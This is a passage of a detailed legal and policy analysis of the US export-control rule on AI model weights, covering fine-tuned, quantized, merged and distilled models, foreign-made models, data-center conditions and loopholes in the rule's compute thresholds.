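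The better reading is that the private training still counts, because the merged weights depend on it and the question under the regulatory text is what additional training went into deriving the model. Otherwise a company could remove an almost entirely private model from control by mixing in 1 percent of the published weights. BIS is unlikely to have accepted that result, though it could have ruled it out by adding one sentence on merging.

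### An adapter shipped alone

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. In a common design, each large grid of weights gets a pair of thin grids, and the model adds the pair's combined output to the large grid's output. A 10,000 by 10,000 grid contains 100 million weights. Two thin grids, 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000, together contain 320,000, or about 0.3 percent as many.

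If the developer merges the adapter into the original weights before shipping them, the result is a fine-tuned model. Sending only the adapter to someone abroad is the least settled of these cases.

A literal reading of the rule favors treating the adapter as controlled, because its numbers are values learned during training and they belong to a model whose training took more than 2 × 10^26 operations. BIS set no minimum share of a model's parameters that a file had to contain to be controlled.

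On the other hand, the file contains none of the original weights and does nothing without them. Training the adapter might have taken only about 10^22 operations. BIS wanted to stop people from acquiring a powerful model, and someone who receives only the adapter hasn't acquired one.

However, the recipient might already have the original weights, lawfully or by theft. An adapter that removed the model's safeguards could then do harm, although a recipient with the original weights could probably train a similar adapter cheaply. A cautious exporter would have asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to classify the file. BIS's published questions and answers on the rule covered chips, allocations and data centers, but not modified weights of any kind.

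### How US law reached models made abroad

The control on weights also covered models that had never been in the United States, through the new foreign direct product rule in section 734.9(l). The rule had two conditions:

1. The weights had to meet the description in 4E091, and a "complete plant" or "major component" of a plant outside the United States had to have produced them. That plant or component had to be under the EAR and in one of nine control-list entries for advanced chips and equipment containing them.
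2. The weights had to be going to "any location worldwide", so this condition excluded nothing.

The word "plant" comes from older rules about factories. BIS explained in the preamble that the chips and servers in a data center would count as major components of a plant. Perkins Coie summarizes the rule more simply, as controlling foreign models trained on advanced chips that are subject to the EAR.

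The main chip entry, 3A090, has two tiers. The upper tier covers chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, and some less powerful chips with high performance for their area. BIS's new worldwide license requirement for chips applied only to the upper tier, but section 734.9(l) names the whole entry. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) includes a table showing that lower-tier chips needed no license for the listed countries. A German company could therefore buy these chips without a license and still bring its model under US law by training on them.

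The chips didn't have to be American-made either. Under a separate rule that BIS expanded at the same time, a foreign-made chip could be subject to the EAR because a manufacturer had used certain US software, technology or equipment to produce it. A model trained in Paris could therefore be subject to US law because it was trained on chips made in Taiwan and designed with American software.

BIS defended this reach by arguing that a foreign model made with US technology posed the same danger as an American one. It had found that many foreign developers of advanced models used such chips or planned to. It also believed that nobody could train a model using more than 10^26 operations without advanced computing equipment.

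A French laboratory whose model was subject to the EAR could still move it without a license in some cases. It could use License Exception AIA to send the weights to its own server in Brazil if the site met the security conditions. But it would have needed a license to give the weights to a company based in Poland, which was not a listed country, and could have expected a refusal.

Section 734.9(l) almost certainly cites the wrong paragraph for the policy on reviewing applications. It cites section 742.6(b)(10), which sets the policy for chips, including the country allocations. The policy for weights is in (b)(14), and BIS stated in the preamble that foreign-made weights would get the same treatment as other 4E091 weights.

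### Note 7, and a European company with its own hardware

BIS addressed modified models in Note 7 to section 734.9(l). The note covers foreign-produced items that someone has trained further or modified after the initial training, and it lists "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". Pruning and merging easily fit under "other techniques".

Note 7 mattered only for models that met the threshold of 10^26 operations. The preamble makes this clearer than the note does by referring to further training of "a foreign-produced 4E091 item". Read literally, the note places in 4E091 "any foreign produced item" that someone trains further, which would include a tiny translation model. An alert by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, repeats this wording without narrowing it.

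Law firms also disagreed about what the note did. ArentFox Schiff took it to mean that further training does not change the status of a foreign-made 4E091 model. WilmerHale read it more broadly, to mean that fine-tuning or quantizing a foreign model on the covered chips would itself bring the model under US law. The table shows where this disagreement matters. In the table, "covered hardware" means chips and servers that trigger section 734.9(l), and every model is above 10^26 training operations.

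| Original model | Hardware used for fine-tuning in Europe | Is the new version under the EAR? |
|---|---|---|
| French, trained in France on covered hardware | Not covered | Yes |
| French, trained in France on hardware that is not covered | Covered | Yes, on WilmerHale's reading |
| French, trained in France on hardware that is not covered | Not covered | Not under section 734.9(l) |
| American, trained in the United States | Not covered | Yes, but not because of section 734.9(l) |

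In the first case, BIS wrote on page 4555 of the preamble that using other hardware for further training would not affect whether a foreign-made 4E091 model was under the EAR. For example, a laboratory in Paris that trained its model on Nvidia chips could not remove it from the EAR by fine-tuning it for a day on older machines.

The preamble does not address the reverse case, in which a company trains a model without any covered hardware and then fine-tunes it on covered chips. WilmerHale's reading seems better, because the covered chips produced the new version of the weights and Note 7 places such versions in 4E091. The old version would stay outside US law. Few companies could have been in this position in January 2025, because it was hard to reach 10^26 operations without covered hardware.

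Suppose instead that a German company lawfully receives the American 2 × 10^26 model and fine-tunes it on hardware that is not covered. Section 734.9(l) doesn't seem to apply, because it requires covered equipment outside the United States, and the only covered equipment was in the American data center where the original was trained.

The new weights would almost certainly remain under the EAR anyway. US-origin items stay under US law wherever they are, and the German company has only adjusted American weights. Even if the company successfully argued that the adjusted file was a new German product, WilmerHale notes that US jurisdiction also covers foreign-made items with more than a minimal amount of US content. Nearly all the training behind this file took place in the United States, so the American share seems unlikely to be minimal. BIS did not explain how to measure that share when fine-tuning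 has slightly changed every weight.

### Did Note 7 apply to American models?

Formally, Note 7 governs only foreign-made models. BIS attached it to the foreign direct product rule and used the term "foreign-produced" twice. A lawyer for an American developer could argue that BIS deliberately left quantization out of 4E091 itself, since it mentioned quantization in the note.

This argument is not very persuasive. Model weights have only one entry, 4E091, and Note 7 describes what it includes. If quantization took American models out of 4E091 but left French ones in, US export law would be stricter on models made in France than on models made in California, even though BIS had argued that the danger was the same in both places.

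BIS may also have put the note where it did for a simpler reason. A foreign model's status depended on the equipment that produced it, so its owner had an obvious incentive to modify it on different equipment and call it a new product. An American model's origin did not depend on the type of chip, so its owner could not make that argument. Note 7 is therefore good evidence of how BIS understood 4E091, but a quantized American model was subject to control without it.

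### Fine-tuning in approved data centers

BIS set a separate and very different allowance for fine-tuning controlled models than for open models. It applied to "validated end users", companies that BIS had approved to receive large quantities of chips for data centers without a license for each shipment. In return, these companies had to follow the guidelines in Supplement No. 10 to part 748.

Paragraph 7 prohibited these companies from training a 4E091 model outside the listed countries without BIS's permission. It also prohibited them from renting computing power for such training to a company headquartered outside those countries. However, they could fine-tune a controlled model if this used no more than 25 percent of the original model's training operations.

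For the 2 × 10^26 model, the limit is 5 × 10^25 operations, enough for about 8 trillion tokens of further training. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would reach that limit in 58 days. An approved American company could therefore have used its data center in Brazil to adapt the model thoroughly to Portuguese and Brazilian law.

The modified model would have remained controlled, with a total of up to 2.5 × 10^26 operations. The company could have run it in Brazil and sold access to it, since paragraph 7 expressly allowed customers to use models through an API, but it would have needed a license to give the weights to a Brazilian bank. If the company had instead modified an open model and stayed within the allowance for those models, the new weights would have been outside 4E091, and the company could have sent them to the bank without a license under that entry.

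BIS did not say whether the 25 percent limit reset after each round of fine-tuning. If it did, three rounds at the limit would raise the model's training compute from 2 × 10^26 to 3.9 × 10^26 operations. The word "original" suggests that BIS meant a single limit, measured against the model before any fine-tuning.

Paragraph 7 also produces an odd result near the threshold. Suppose the American company wants to add 2 × 10^25 operations in Brazil to a closed model of 9 × 10^25. The starting model is not controlled, but the finished one, at 1.1 × 10^26, would be. The company would be training a 4E091 model "in part" outside the listed countries, which paragraph 7 prohibits. The fine-tuning exception does not clearly help, because it covers fine-tuning of a model already in 4E091. Read literally, the guidelines let the company add 5 × 10^25 operations to a powerful controlled model but not 2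 × 10^25 to a weaker uncontrolled one, which BIS probably did not intend.

A related provision for chips had no fine-tuning allowance. Covington notes that a buyer in a listed country that obtained chips under License Exception AIA had to promise not to let companies from outside those countries use them to train 4E091 models. Since Technical Note 2 treats fine-tuning as training, a British cloud company relying on that exception apparently could not have rented the chips to a Brazilian company for even a small fine-tune of a controlled model. An approved data center could have allowed such fine-tuning, up to the 25 percent limit.

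### Where an approved company could keep the weights

Paragraph 8 limited where a validated end user could store or send 4E091 weights, including those of a fine-tuned version. There were two permitted kinds of location:

- facilities in the listed countries
- facilities elsewhere, except in Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, if a company headquartered in a listed country owned or operated them and they met the security conditions in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 by January 15, 2026

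Paragraph 8 made the fine-tuning allowance useful mainly to American companies and others from the listed countries. BIS could approve a Brazilian company as a validated end user for chips, and paragraph 7 by itself would let that company fine-tune a controlled model in Brazil. But fine-tuning ordinarily requires a copy of the weights at the data center, and paragraph 8 would not allow one there if a Brazilian company both owned and operated the site.

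Brazilian customers could still adapt a closed model through the fine-tuning APIs that some developers offer. The customer sends training examples, and the developer keeps the resulting weights. BIS expected this to continue, since it named fine-tuning in paragraph 15 as an acceptable use of a tightly controlled interface.

### Should a much weaker copy have stayed controlled?

If a developer compresses the model by pruning 99 percent of its trillion weights, or by rounding them too crudely, the result may perform worse than a small open model that anyone can download. BIS would still require a license for the compressed model, because its total would be 2 × 10^26 operations.

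BIS exempted closed models that open ones had overtaken, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal them. Nobody would bother to steal a badly weakened copy of a powerful model either. Note 2 is hard to reconcile with this reasoning, because it would have kept such a copy under control, while the preamble's capability test would have released it.

The rule could have burdened companies that compress models to run on phones and laptops. A company that installed a small, pruned version of its best model on devices sold in Brazil would have been exporting 4E091 weights, unless it had made them freely available enough to count as published. To avoid this, it might have had to train a small model from scratch, even if the new model was just as capable as the pruned one.

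BIS's argument about diversion is much stronger for moderate compression. Storing weights at lower precision can preserve most of a model's ability while making the file easier to steal and use. A thief who needed six months to copy the two-terabyte original could copy the 4-bit version in about six and a half weeks at the same transfer rate. The smaller version also needs less memory to run, which would help a military or terrorist group that has trouble getting advanced chips. If quantization had ended the control, any exporter could have rounded the weights slightly and sent a nearly unchanged model abroad without a license.

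The recipient of a weakened copy could retrain it and recover some of the lost ability. The amount recovered would depend on how badly the copy was damaged and on the recipient's computing power. A copy with most of its weights intact would be a far better starting point than one with 1 percent of them.

BIS was therefore right to control compressed models by default, but it should have allowed exceptions for weak ones. It could have let a developer show, with benchmarks and retraining tests, that a compressed model was no more useful to a thief than the best open model. Section 748.3(f), which BIS added for classification requests about AI models, did not allow this. It let an exporter ask BIS to confirm that a model's training had used few enough operations to exempt it, and compression does not reduce that number.

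## Was a model trained on another model's outputs controlled?

A model trained on another model's outputs could be controlled even if its own training took far fewer than 10^26 operations. In Technical Note 3 to ECCN 4E091, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required some developers to also count the computing behind their training data. If more than ten percent of a model's training used unpublished data from one closed model, the developer had to count all the operations used to train that closed model.

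Developers call this kind of training distillation. They have a stronger model, the teacher, answer many prompts, and then train another model, the student, to give similar answers. The teacher's answers are synthetic data. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from an online course on training language models, defines synthetic data as any training data that another AI model generated at least in part.

"Distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and in the original 2015 method, the student model learned to match all the teacher model's probabilities. APIs don't reveal enough of these probabilities for that, as Interconnects points out, so people who distill through an API usually train on the text alone.

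A student model benefits from the computing used to train its teacher, and sometimes outperforms the teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was once ahead of its larger model, Opus, and Interconnects attributes much of this lead to distillation from versions of Opus.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that distillation was often more efficient than ordinary training if the computing used to train the teacher was left out, but needed more computing than ordinary training if it was included. BIS didn't explain Technical Note 3 in the preamble, but it presumably wanted to stop developers from leaving out the teacher's training.

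### The ten percent test

The count for a student with one teacher takes three steps:

1. Work out what share of the student's training operations used unpublished data from that teacher. If the share is ten percent or less, add nothing.
2. If it is more, add the operations the teacher used to generate the data.
3. If the teacher's weights are unpublished, add the operations used to train the teacher too.

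Suppose a student's own training took 5 × 10^25 operations, and 20 percent of them used unpublished data from a closed teacher. Training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations, and generating the data took 10^24. The student's count is 5 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^26 + 10^24, or 2.51 × 10^26. The student therefore meets the 4E091 threshold, although its own training used only half the required operations.

The table changes one fact at a time.

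| Change to the example | Operations counted | At or above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.51 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Only 8 percent of the training uses the teacher's data | 5 × 10^25 | No |
| The teacher's weights are published | 5.1 × 10^25 | No |
| The data is published | 5 × 10^25 | No |

A developer that used the teacher's data for exactly ten percent of the student's training would report 5 × 10^25 operations, but if it used slightly more, it would have to report about five times as many.

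The test measures operations, so a small dataset can pass it if the developer uses it repeatedly. The usual convention, which *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) follows, is to count a token each time the model trains on it. If 6 percent of a dataset is synthetic, and the developer trains on that part twice and the rest once, synthetic data accounts for 11.3 percent of the training.

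"Published" means the same for data as for weights. AI-generated text on public websites therefore never triggers the addition, however much of it a developer collects. Neither does a public dataset like Stanford Alpaca, which contains about 10 million tokens generated with a closed OpenAI model. Answers that a company collects privately through an API are unpublished, and BIS made no exception for data taken without permission, so the test also covers what CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls "adversarial distillation" of American models.

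### Open teachers and open starting points

Generating the data can take more computing than training on it. By BIS's formula, a teacher uses about two operations per parameter to generate a token, and the student uses six per parameter to train on it. A teacher with ten times as many active parameters as the student therefore uses more than three times as many operations per token. The 10^24 in the example is thus low for a large teacher and a small student, unless the student trains on the same data many times.

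A student model could become controlled even if its teacher was open, provided the teacher generated enough of its training data. Suppose a student's training takes 8 × 10^25 operations, and a quarter of those operations use unpublished data generated by an open teacher ten times the student's size. If the student uses each token once, generating the data takes about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to almost 1.5 × 10^26. The developer might claim the allowance for models "derived from" published ones, but the whole total would then count as additional training, far above the allowance's limit.

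Technical Note 3 was unlikely to affect most small developers, because they start from an open model. Technical Note 2 defines operations to include pre-training, so the ten percent is a share of all the model's training, not just the fine-tuning. Pre-training an open model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A developer could then fine-tune it on more than 1.6 trillion tokens generated by a closed model before reaching ten percent. The test was much more likely to affect a company that trained its own model from scratch and included a large amount of synthetic data in the pre-training.

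### Several teachers

BIS treated variants of a model, "such as different checkpoints or fine-tuned variants", as a single teacher. A student that gets 6 percent of its training from a closed model and another 6 percent from a fine-tuned version of that model therefore counts as having one teacher that supplied 12 percent. BIS didn't say whether a smaller model distilled from the closed model would also be a variant.

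With unrelated teachers, the text is harder to apply. If "multiple models" with unpublished weights generated data used for more than ten percent of the training, the developer counts only the training of the most heavily trained one. Suppose the student in the example has two closed teachers, trained with 2 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and each supplies the data for 6 percent of its training. There are two ways to read the clause:

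- Adding the shares gives 12 percent, so the larger teacher's training counts. The student's total is at least 2.5 × 10^26, and it is controlled.
- Testing each teacher alone gives 6 percent both times, so nothing counts. The total is 5 × 10^25, and the student is not controlled.

Adding the shares seems right because BIS used the word "single" in the basic test but dropped it here, and because the clause refers to data from several models together. The best argument for testing each teacher alone is the word "only", which suggests that BIS wanted to limit what a developer had to add, not create another reason for adding it.

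The clause also leaves out, probably by accident, the condition that the data be unpublished. It mentions only the teacher's training, so the operations used to generate the data may not count if no single teacher exceeds ten percent.

The last part of the note prohibits counting any training operation twice. In BIS's example, model A helps train models B and C, which both help train model D, and A's operations count only once toward D's total. The example would be strange if the developer counted only the larger of B and C, because A's operations could then never be counted twice. It makes more sense if B and C both count when each passes ten percent alone, and the "multiple models" clause covers only teachers that pass ten percent when combined. On that reading, the developer of a student model with two closed teachers at 15 percent each would have to add the training operations of both.

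The prohibition on double counting is most useful when a model learns from its own outputs. Suppose a developer trains a closed model with 6 × 10^25 operations, has it generate new data, and then trains it on that data with another 2 × 10^25. Training on the generated data accounts for a quarter of the training operations, and the teacher is an earlier checkpoint of the student. Counting the teacher's training twice would bring the total to 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Counting it once gives 8 × 10^25, plus the operations used to generate the data.

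Lawyers and researchers have published few interpretations of Technical Note 3. The summaries by WilmerHale and ArentFox Schiff explain the exemptions in Notes 1 and 2 but don't mention synthetic data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) cites the diffusion rule as an example of a compute threshold and proposes its own principles for counting compute, but doesn't discuss Note 3.

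### A weak student could inherit a huge count

BIS set no minimum size for the student. Suppose an American company trains a model with a billion parameters to run on phones, using a trillion tokens. The training takes 6 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. A fifth of the tokens come from the company's closed model, which has a trillion parameters and took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Generating those tokens takes 4 × 10^23 operations.

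The phone model's count is slightly over 2 × 10^26, so it falls under 4E091. Its own training makes up about 0.003 percent of that. Unlike a pruned copy of the large model, it contains none of the original weights, and many open models would easily outperform it.

BIS promised in the preamble to exempt closed models weaker than the best open one, and the phone model clearly fits that description. Under Note 2, however, the company would need a license unless the note's number had risen above the phone model's inherited count.

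The company could argue that "trained utilizing" fewer operations refers only to the operations used in the student model's own training. But the heading of 4E091 also uses "trained utilizing", and the technical notes apply to the whole entry. If the phrase covered only the student's own training, Technical Note 3 would have no effect.

The result is even harder to defend for a foreign company. Suppose a startup in Brazil uses chips covered by the foreign direct product rule to train a similar small model on answers it bought through an American developer's API. The startup could have bought as many answers as it liked, but it would have needed a US license to give its own model to a Brazilian bank, and BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial.

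The startup probably couldn't have worked out its count, either, because developers of closed models seldom disclose their training compute. Casper and colleagues anticipated this problem and recommended allowing reasonable estimates, backed by a report explaining them, but BIS made no such provision in 4E091.

An exception based on benchmarks would have solved this problem, as it would have for weak compressed models. Another option was to limit what the student inherited. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act, which left it unclear whether to count a teacher's training if the teacher was itself below the threshold. They recommended that regulators assume distillation and similar techniques can reduce the computing needed by a factor of up to about ten.

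One way to apply this is to multiply the number of operations used to train the student by up to ten. The student in the first example would then count as 5 × 10^26 operations at most, which is above the threshold, and the phone model would count as 6 × 10^22, far below it. Both results are more sensible, but the factor of ten is weakly supported. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates of savings come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them.

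### What counted as data?

BIS did not define "data", and teachers can supply other things than text to copy.

| What the closed model supplies | Who produced the text? | Is the closed model's contribution "data"? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for the student to copy | The closed model | Yes |
| Probabilities for each token of an existing text | Usually people | Probably |
| Probabilities for each token of the student's own answers | The student | Probably |
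| Judgments about which of two answers is better | Often the student | Unclear |
| A score for a finished answer | The student | Unclear, but less likely |
| Quality scores used to select web pages | Usually people | No, this is curation |

The argument for counting probabilities is strong. In this kind of distillation, the student learns to reproduce them, so they take the place of the correct answers in an ordinary dataset. They also give the student more information than the text alone, because they cover all the other words the teacher might have chosen, so it would be odd to count the text and ignore the probabilities.

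In a newer method, on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answers and the teacher assigns a probability to every token in them. Lambert explains that a student trained only on its teacher's answers can make a small mistake, reach a situation it never saw in training, and then make more mistakes. Training on its own answers teaches it what to do in those situations.

*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* gives a formula for the computing this takes, with separate terms for training the student, running the teacher and generating the answers. For a student with 100 billion parameters, a teacher with a trillion, and a trillion tokens of answers, each used once, the terms are:

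- training the student: 6 × 10^23 operations
- having the teacher assess the answers: 2 × 10^24
- having the student generate them: 2 × 10^23

An exporter could argue that the student is the data-generation model here, because it produced the text. Neither the teacher's 2 × 10^24 operations nor its own training would then be counted. The argument has some basis, but the developer chose the method to transfer the teacher's ability, and the teacher did most of the computing.

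Lambert points out that matching probabilities token by token requires the teacher and student to split text into tokens the same way. This is one reason the method is most common within a single company's family of models. The question therefore mattered most to large laboratories that made small closed models from bigger ones.

Grades are harder to classify. When a closed model grades the student's answers in reinforcement learning, the student trains on its own text, and each grade affects only how strongly it learns from that text. That suggests a grade isn't data in BIS's sense. But a saved list of judgments about which answer is better looks very much like a dataset, even though it may contain no more information than the grades.

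A broad reading would have affected many companies. Lambert describes AI feedback as the default and estimates that an AI judgment costs less than a cent, compared with one to ten dollars or more for a human one. Every operation spent on a graded answer arguably "involves" the grade, so a model graded by another model throughout a long training run could pass the ten percent threshold and have all of the grader's training operations counted toward its own total.

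### DeepSeek's distilled models, Olmo 3 and Composer 2.5

The best-known distilled models of the time were six small ones that DeepSeek published with R1. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning open Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. None needed a license, because DeepSeek had published their weights.

A company that had made the same models privately wouldn't have needed a license either. The largest has 70 billion parameters, and its pre-training took roughly 6.3 × 10^24 operations. One pass through the training examples would add only 0.05 percent, even if they averaged 10,000 tokens. R1's weights were open, so its own training would not have counted. Even if it had counted, adding R1's estimated 4.0 × 10^24 operations would bring the total to about a tenth of the threshold.

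If R1 had been closed and trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the result would have been the same, because the share of training on R1's outputs would still have been far below ten percent. This is a serious weakness in the test, because DeepSeek reported large gains in reasoning from a very small amount of training. A developer could greatly improve a model with a closed teacher's answers without adding the teacher's operations to the model's count, while a weak model trained from scratch on more of those answers would inherit the teacher's full count.

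DeepSeek-V3 illustrates the same problem. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek distilled R1's abilities into V3 but left R1 out when it reported that V3 had cost less than $6 million to develop. In such cases, they would count the training of the teacher model and exclude only resources that other developers had made openly available. Under Technical Note 3, R1 would probably not have counted toward V3's total, since the distillation took place after pre-training, when developers typically used only about one percent of a model's training compute.

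Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the better-documented recent users of synthetic data. Interconnects, whose author worked on the model, describes a fine-tuning dataset of 20 billion tokens, of the kind developers can build from another model's outputs, and millions of hours of chip time spent on synthetic data. A dataset's share of a model's training operations is about the same as its share of the training tokens, so 20 billion tokens could pass ten percent only if the model trained on fewer than 200 billion in total. Models of this kind usually train on trillions. Olmo 3 was exempt whatever the share, because its weights are public.

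Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5 is a closer case. According to Lambert, a judge checked the model's attempts at coding tasks against a list of common bugs. When the judge found one, it inserted a hint, and the model, serving as its own teacher, then learned to produce the corrected continuation without the hint.

Cursor itself did about 3.3 × 10^25 of the roughly 3.9 × 10^25 operations in Composer 2.5's training. If more than ten percent of the total involved training on the model's own unpublished attempts, Technical Note 3 appears to require counting the operations used to generate those attempts. Technical Note 2 left open whether such operations count, and this would settle the question for large reinforcement learning runs.

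If Cursor's figure excludes those operations, they could add about 1.1 × 10^25, for a total of 5 × 10^25, assuming that Cursor trained only on such attempts and used each token once. To reach the threshold, the model would have had to generate more than five times as many tokens as it trained on.

The judge model could make a much bigger difference. Suppose it was a separate closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and its hints counted as data for more than ten percent of the training. Composer 2.5's count would be about 2.4 × 10^26, and Cursor would need a license to export the weights unless the Note 2 number was higher. If the hints were only feedback, the judge's training would not count, and Composer 2.5 would remain uncontrolled.

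## How could the rule have been evaded?

A company could have legally avoided the control on model weights by publishing its model, using a closed model's answers for up to ten percent of a new model's training, or selling API access anywhere. Theft and false reporting were illegal, but BIS would have found them hard to detect.

Section 764.2(h) of the EAR also bans actions taken "with intent to evade" the regulations. BIS could have used it against a scheme whose only purpose was evasion, but proving intent would have been difficult because companies also publish models and datasets for ordinary business reasons.

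| Route | Who identified it | The rule's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing one version to free the next | BIS accepted publication; the use of a chain follows from the text | None |
| Adapting open models for military use | Commentators | None, though BIS promised to monitor open models |
| Keeping a closed model's data to ten percent, or publishing it first | Follows from the text | None |
| Understating training compute | Follows from the text | Classification requests, but no routine check |
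| Training on a US cloud for a foreign parent | BIS | Red flag 28, a warning to cloud providers |
| Stealing weights | BIS | Security conditions for some data centers |
| Distilling a closed model through its API | AI companies and US officials; BIS chose to leave APIs open | A duty to secure some APIs |

### Publishing early and finishing in private

A company that publishes its best model can no longer sell exclusive access to it, so it could have kept more of the value by publishing an unfinished version. Suppose an American company wants to sell a customer in Brazil the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It publishes the weights after 2.8 × 10^26 operations and finishes the training in private. The last 2 × 10^25 operations are within the allowance for models built on published weights, so the company can send the finished model to Brazil without a license.

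Competitors would get a model with 93 percent of the training, but the last 7 percent could be worth a lot because developers usually teach a model to reason, write code and follow instructions after pre-training. BIS seems to have created the allowance with outside users in mind, but nothing in Note 1 stops the original developer from using it.

Partners could also have passed a model from one to the next, restarting the allowance with each publication. Even a brief upload to an obscure website might have counted as publication.

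All of this would probably have worked legally, but it makes little sense as a way to avoid one license, because the company would have to give nearly the whole model to everyone to supply a single Brazilian customer. The route would mainly have helped companies that already had a reason to publish. It would also have been the worst outcome for security, since BIS would have preferred one licensed customer to unlimited downloads.

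### Adapting open models for military use

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's open Llama 2 13B into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They used about 100,000 records of military dialogue. If each record had 1,000 tokens, one pass through the data would take about 8 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the allowance.

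The diffusion rule did nothing to prevent this, and the separate controls on military uses in part 744 of the EAR didn't cover published weights either. Meta's terms banned military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them against a foreign army.

ChatBIT's base model was small and old, and the report doesn't show that the chatbot gave the army a significant advantage. Such uses become more concerning as open models improve.

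### Working around the ten percent test

Technical Note 3 added a closed teacher model's training operations to a student model's count only if the teacher's unpublished data accounted for more than ten percent of the student's training. A model could stay uncontrolled with just under 10^26 operations, so a developer could have used almost 10^25 of them to train a student on one closed model's answers without adding the teacher's operations. For a student with 400 billion parameters, that is about 4 trillion tokens, which would have been enough for most developers.

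A developer that did need more could have published the data before training on it. The teacher's training then would not have counted, whatever the share. Publishing a dataset helps competitors, but it gives away much less than publishing a model. If the answers came from another company's API, publishing them might have broken that company's terms, but a breach would not have affected the test. The note refers to data that "was not" published, which suggests that publishing it after training would have been too late.

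An open model could also have served as an intermediary:

1. A developer trains a small model on a closed model's answers.
2. It publishes the small model's weights.
3. It uses the small model to generate the data for a third model, which it keeps private.

A developer could have distilled a closed model into a small one, published the small model's weights, and used it to generate training data for a new model. Because the small model's weights were published, neither its training nor the closed model's would have counted toward the new model's training operations. Of the operations behind the data, only those used to generate it would have counted. BIS could have objected that the small model was a "variant" of the closed one, but it never said whether distillation creates a variant.

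These routes follow from the rule's text and would have worked well. Technical Note 3 would mostly have caught developers that relied heavily on private data from a closed model and either couldn't publish that data or didn't know the rule well.

### Understating the compute

An exporter could classify its own model, and only the developer had complete training records. BIS could ask to see records, and companies approved as validated end users had to report their advanced chips twice a year. BIS could have used the number of chips to calculate the most computing a company could have done, but not how the company had divided it among its models.

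President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. BIS could have compared classifications with those reports, but President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, five days after the diffusion rule appeared in the Federal Register.

Outside estimates of training compute, such as Epoch AI's, are accurate to within a factor of three at best, which is too rough to replace developers' own reports. If a developer had reported 9 × 10^25 operations for a model that actually took 2 × 10^26, an outside estimate could not have proved the report wrong.

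Lying would still have been risky for a large American company, because many employees know how much computing a training run uses and a false statement to BIS is an offense. Companies would more likely have settled every unclear question in their own favor. For example, a developer near the threshold could have left out the computing used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning and had a reasonable argument for doing so.

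### Training on an American cloud

BIS was worried about foreign companies acting through subsidiaries. The preamble cites reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips, and BIS thought the risk was even greater with weights.

A foreign company could train a model without buying chips. For example, a Brazilian company could set up a subsidiary in Texas, which would rent an American cluster and train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The cloud provider would deliver the weights in Texas, so nothing would have left the country and no license would be needed yet. If an employee then copied the file to São Paulo, that would be an export, and BIS would have reviewed the license application under a presumption of denial.

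BIS addressed this by adding red flag 28 to its "Know Your Customer" guidance. An exporter that sees one of these warning signs is expected to ask questions before going ahead. Red flag 28 applied when a provider helped train a 4E091 model for a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the listed countries. The provider was expected to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, to apply for a license or tell the customer to apply. A provider that ignored the warning risked having "aided and abetted" a violation.

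The preamble and the regulatory text describe the flag differently. The preamble discusses American cloud providers serving the US subsidiaries of foreign companies. The regulatory text, on page 4557, covers any customer with a headquarters or parent outside the listed countries, including a Brazilian company that rents the cluster directly. It also covers "other computing products or services" and isn't limited to providers in the United States.

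The flag had several weaknesses:

- The customer could say that it had no plans to export the model. A provider with evidence to the contrary couldn't simply accept this, but it might not have any.
- The provider had to know that the model was above the threshold. If the customer divided the training equally among three clouds, each would see only 5 × 10^25 operations.
- The parent didn't need the file. Its staff in São Paulo could use the model through an API while the weights stayed in Texas, and 4E091 did not restrict that.

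Another part of the rule set a stronger barrier. It barred validated end users, and their parents and subsidiaries, from training 4E091 models for companies based outside the listed countries. A large American cloud company that wanted validated end user status for its foreign data centers would therefore have had to refuse such customers at home too. Red flag 28 mattered most for providers without that status.

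The waiver for deemed exports might even have helped the subsidiary. It covered permanent employees of any company headquartered in a listed country, so a company with its own headquarters in Texas could have argued that its Brazilian engineers were allowed to see the weights.

Red flag 28 would probably have deterred established cloud companies from knowingly helping a customer move weights abroad, because they had a lot to lose. But it would have done little to stop a customer that was prepared to lie.

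### Stealing the weights

BIS thought storing a model abroad raised the risk of theft even if the user was trustworthy and the country was an ally. Its main technical safeguard was paragraph 15 of Supplement No. 10, which required the operator to cap each interface's output rate at the level needed for its proper purpose. If that rate was above the six-month mark, the interface had to be a "narrow, well-defined API", such as one for asking questions or fine-tuning.

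Someone could extract the weights of a two-terabyte model in six months by copying about 127 kilobytes a second. A monitoring tool that needs only one kilobyte a second would take 63 years to leak the model. A busy chat service could exceed the six-month rate, because at four bytes a token, 127 kilobytes a second is only about 32,000 tokens a second for all users combined. A service above that rate could continue, but its interface had to be restricted enough that users could get answers but not pieces of the weight file.

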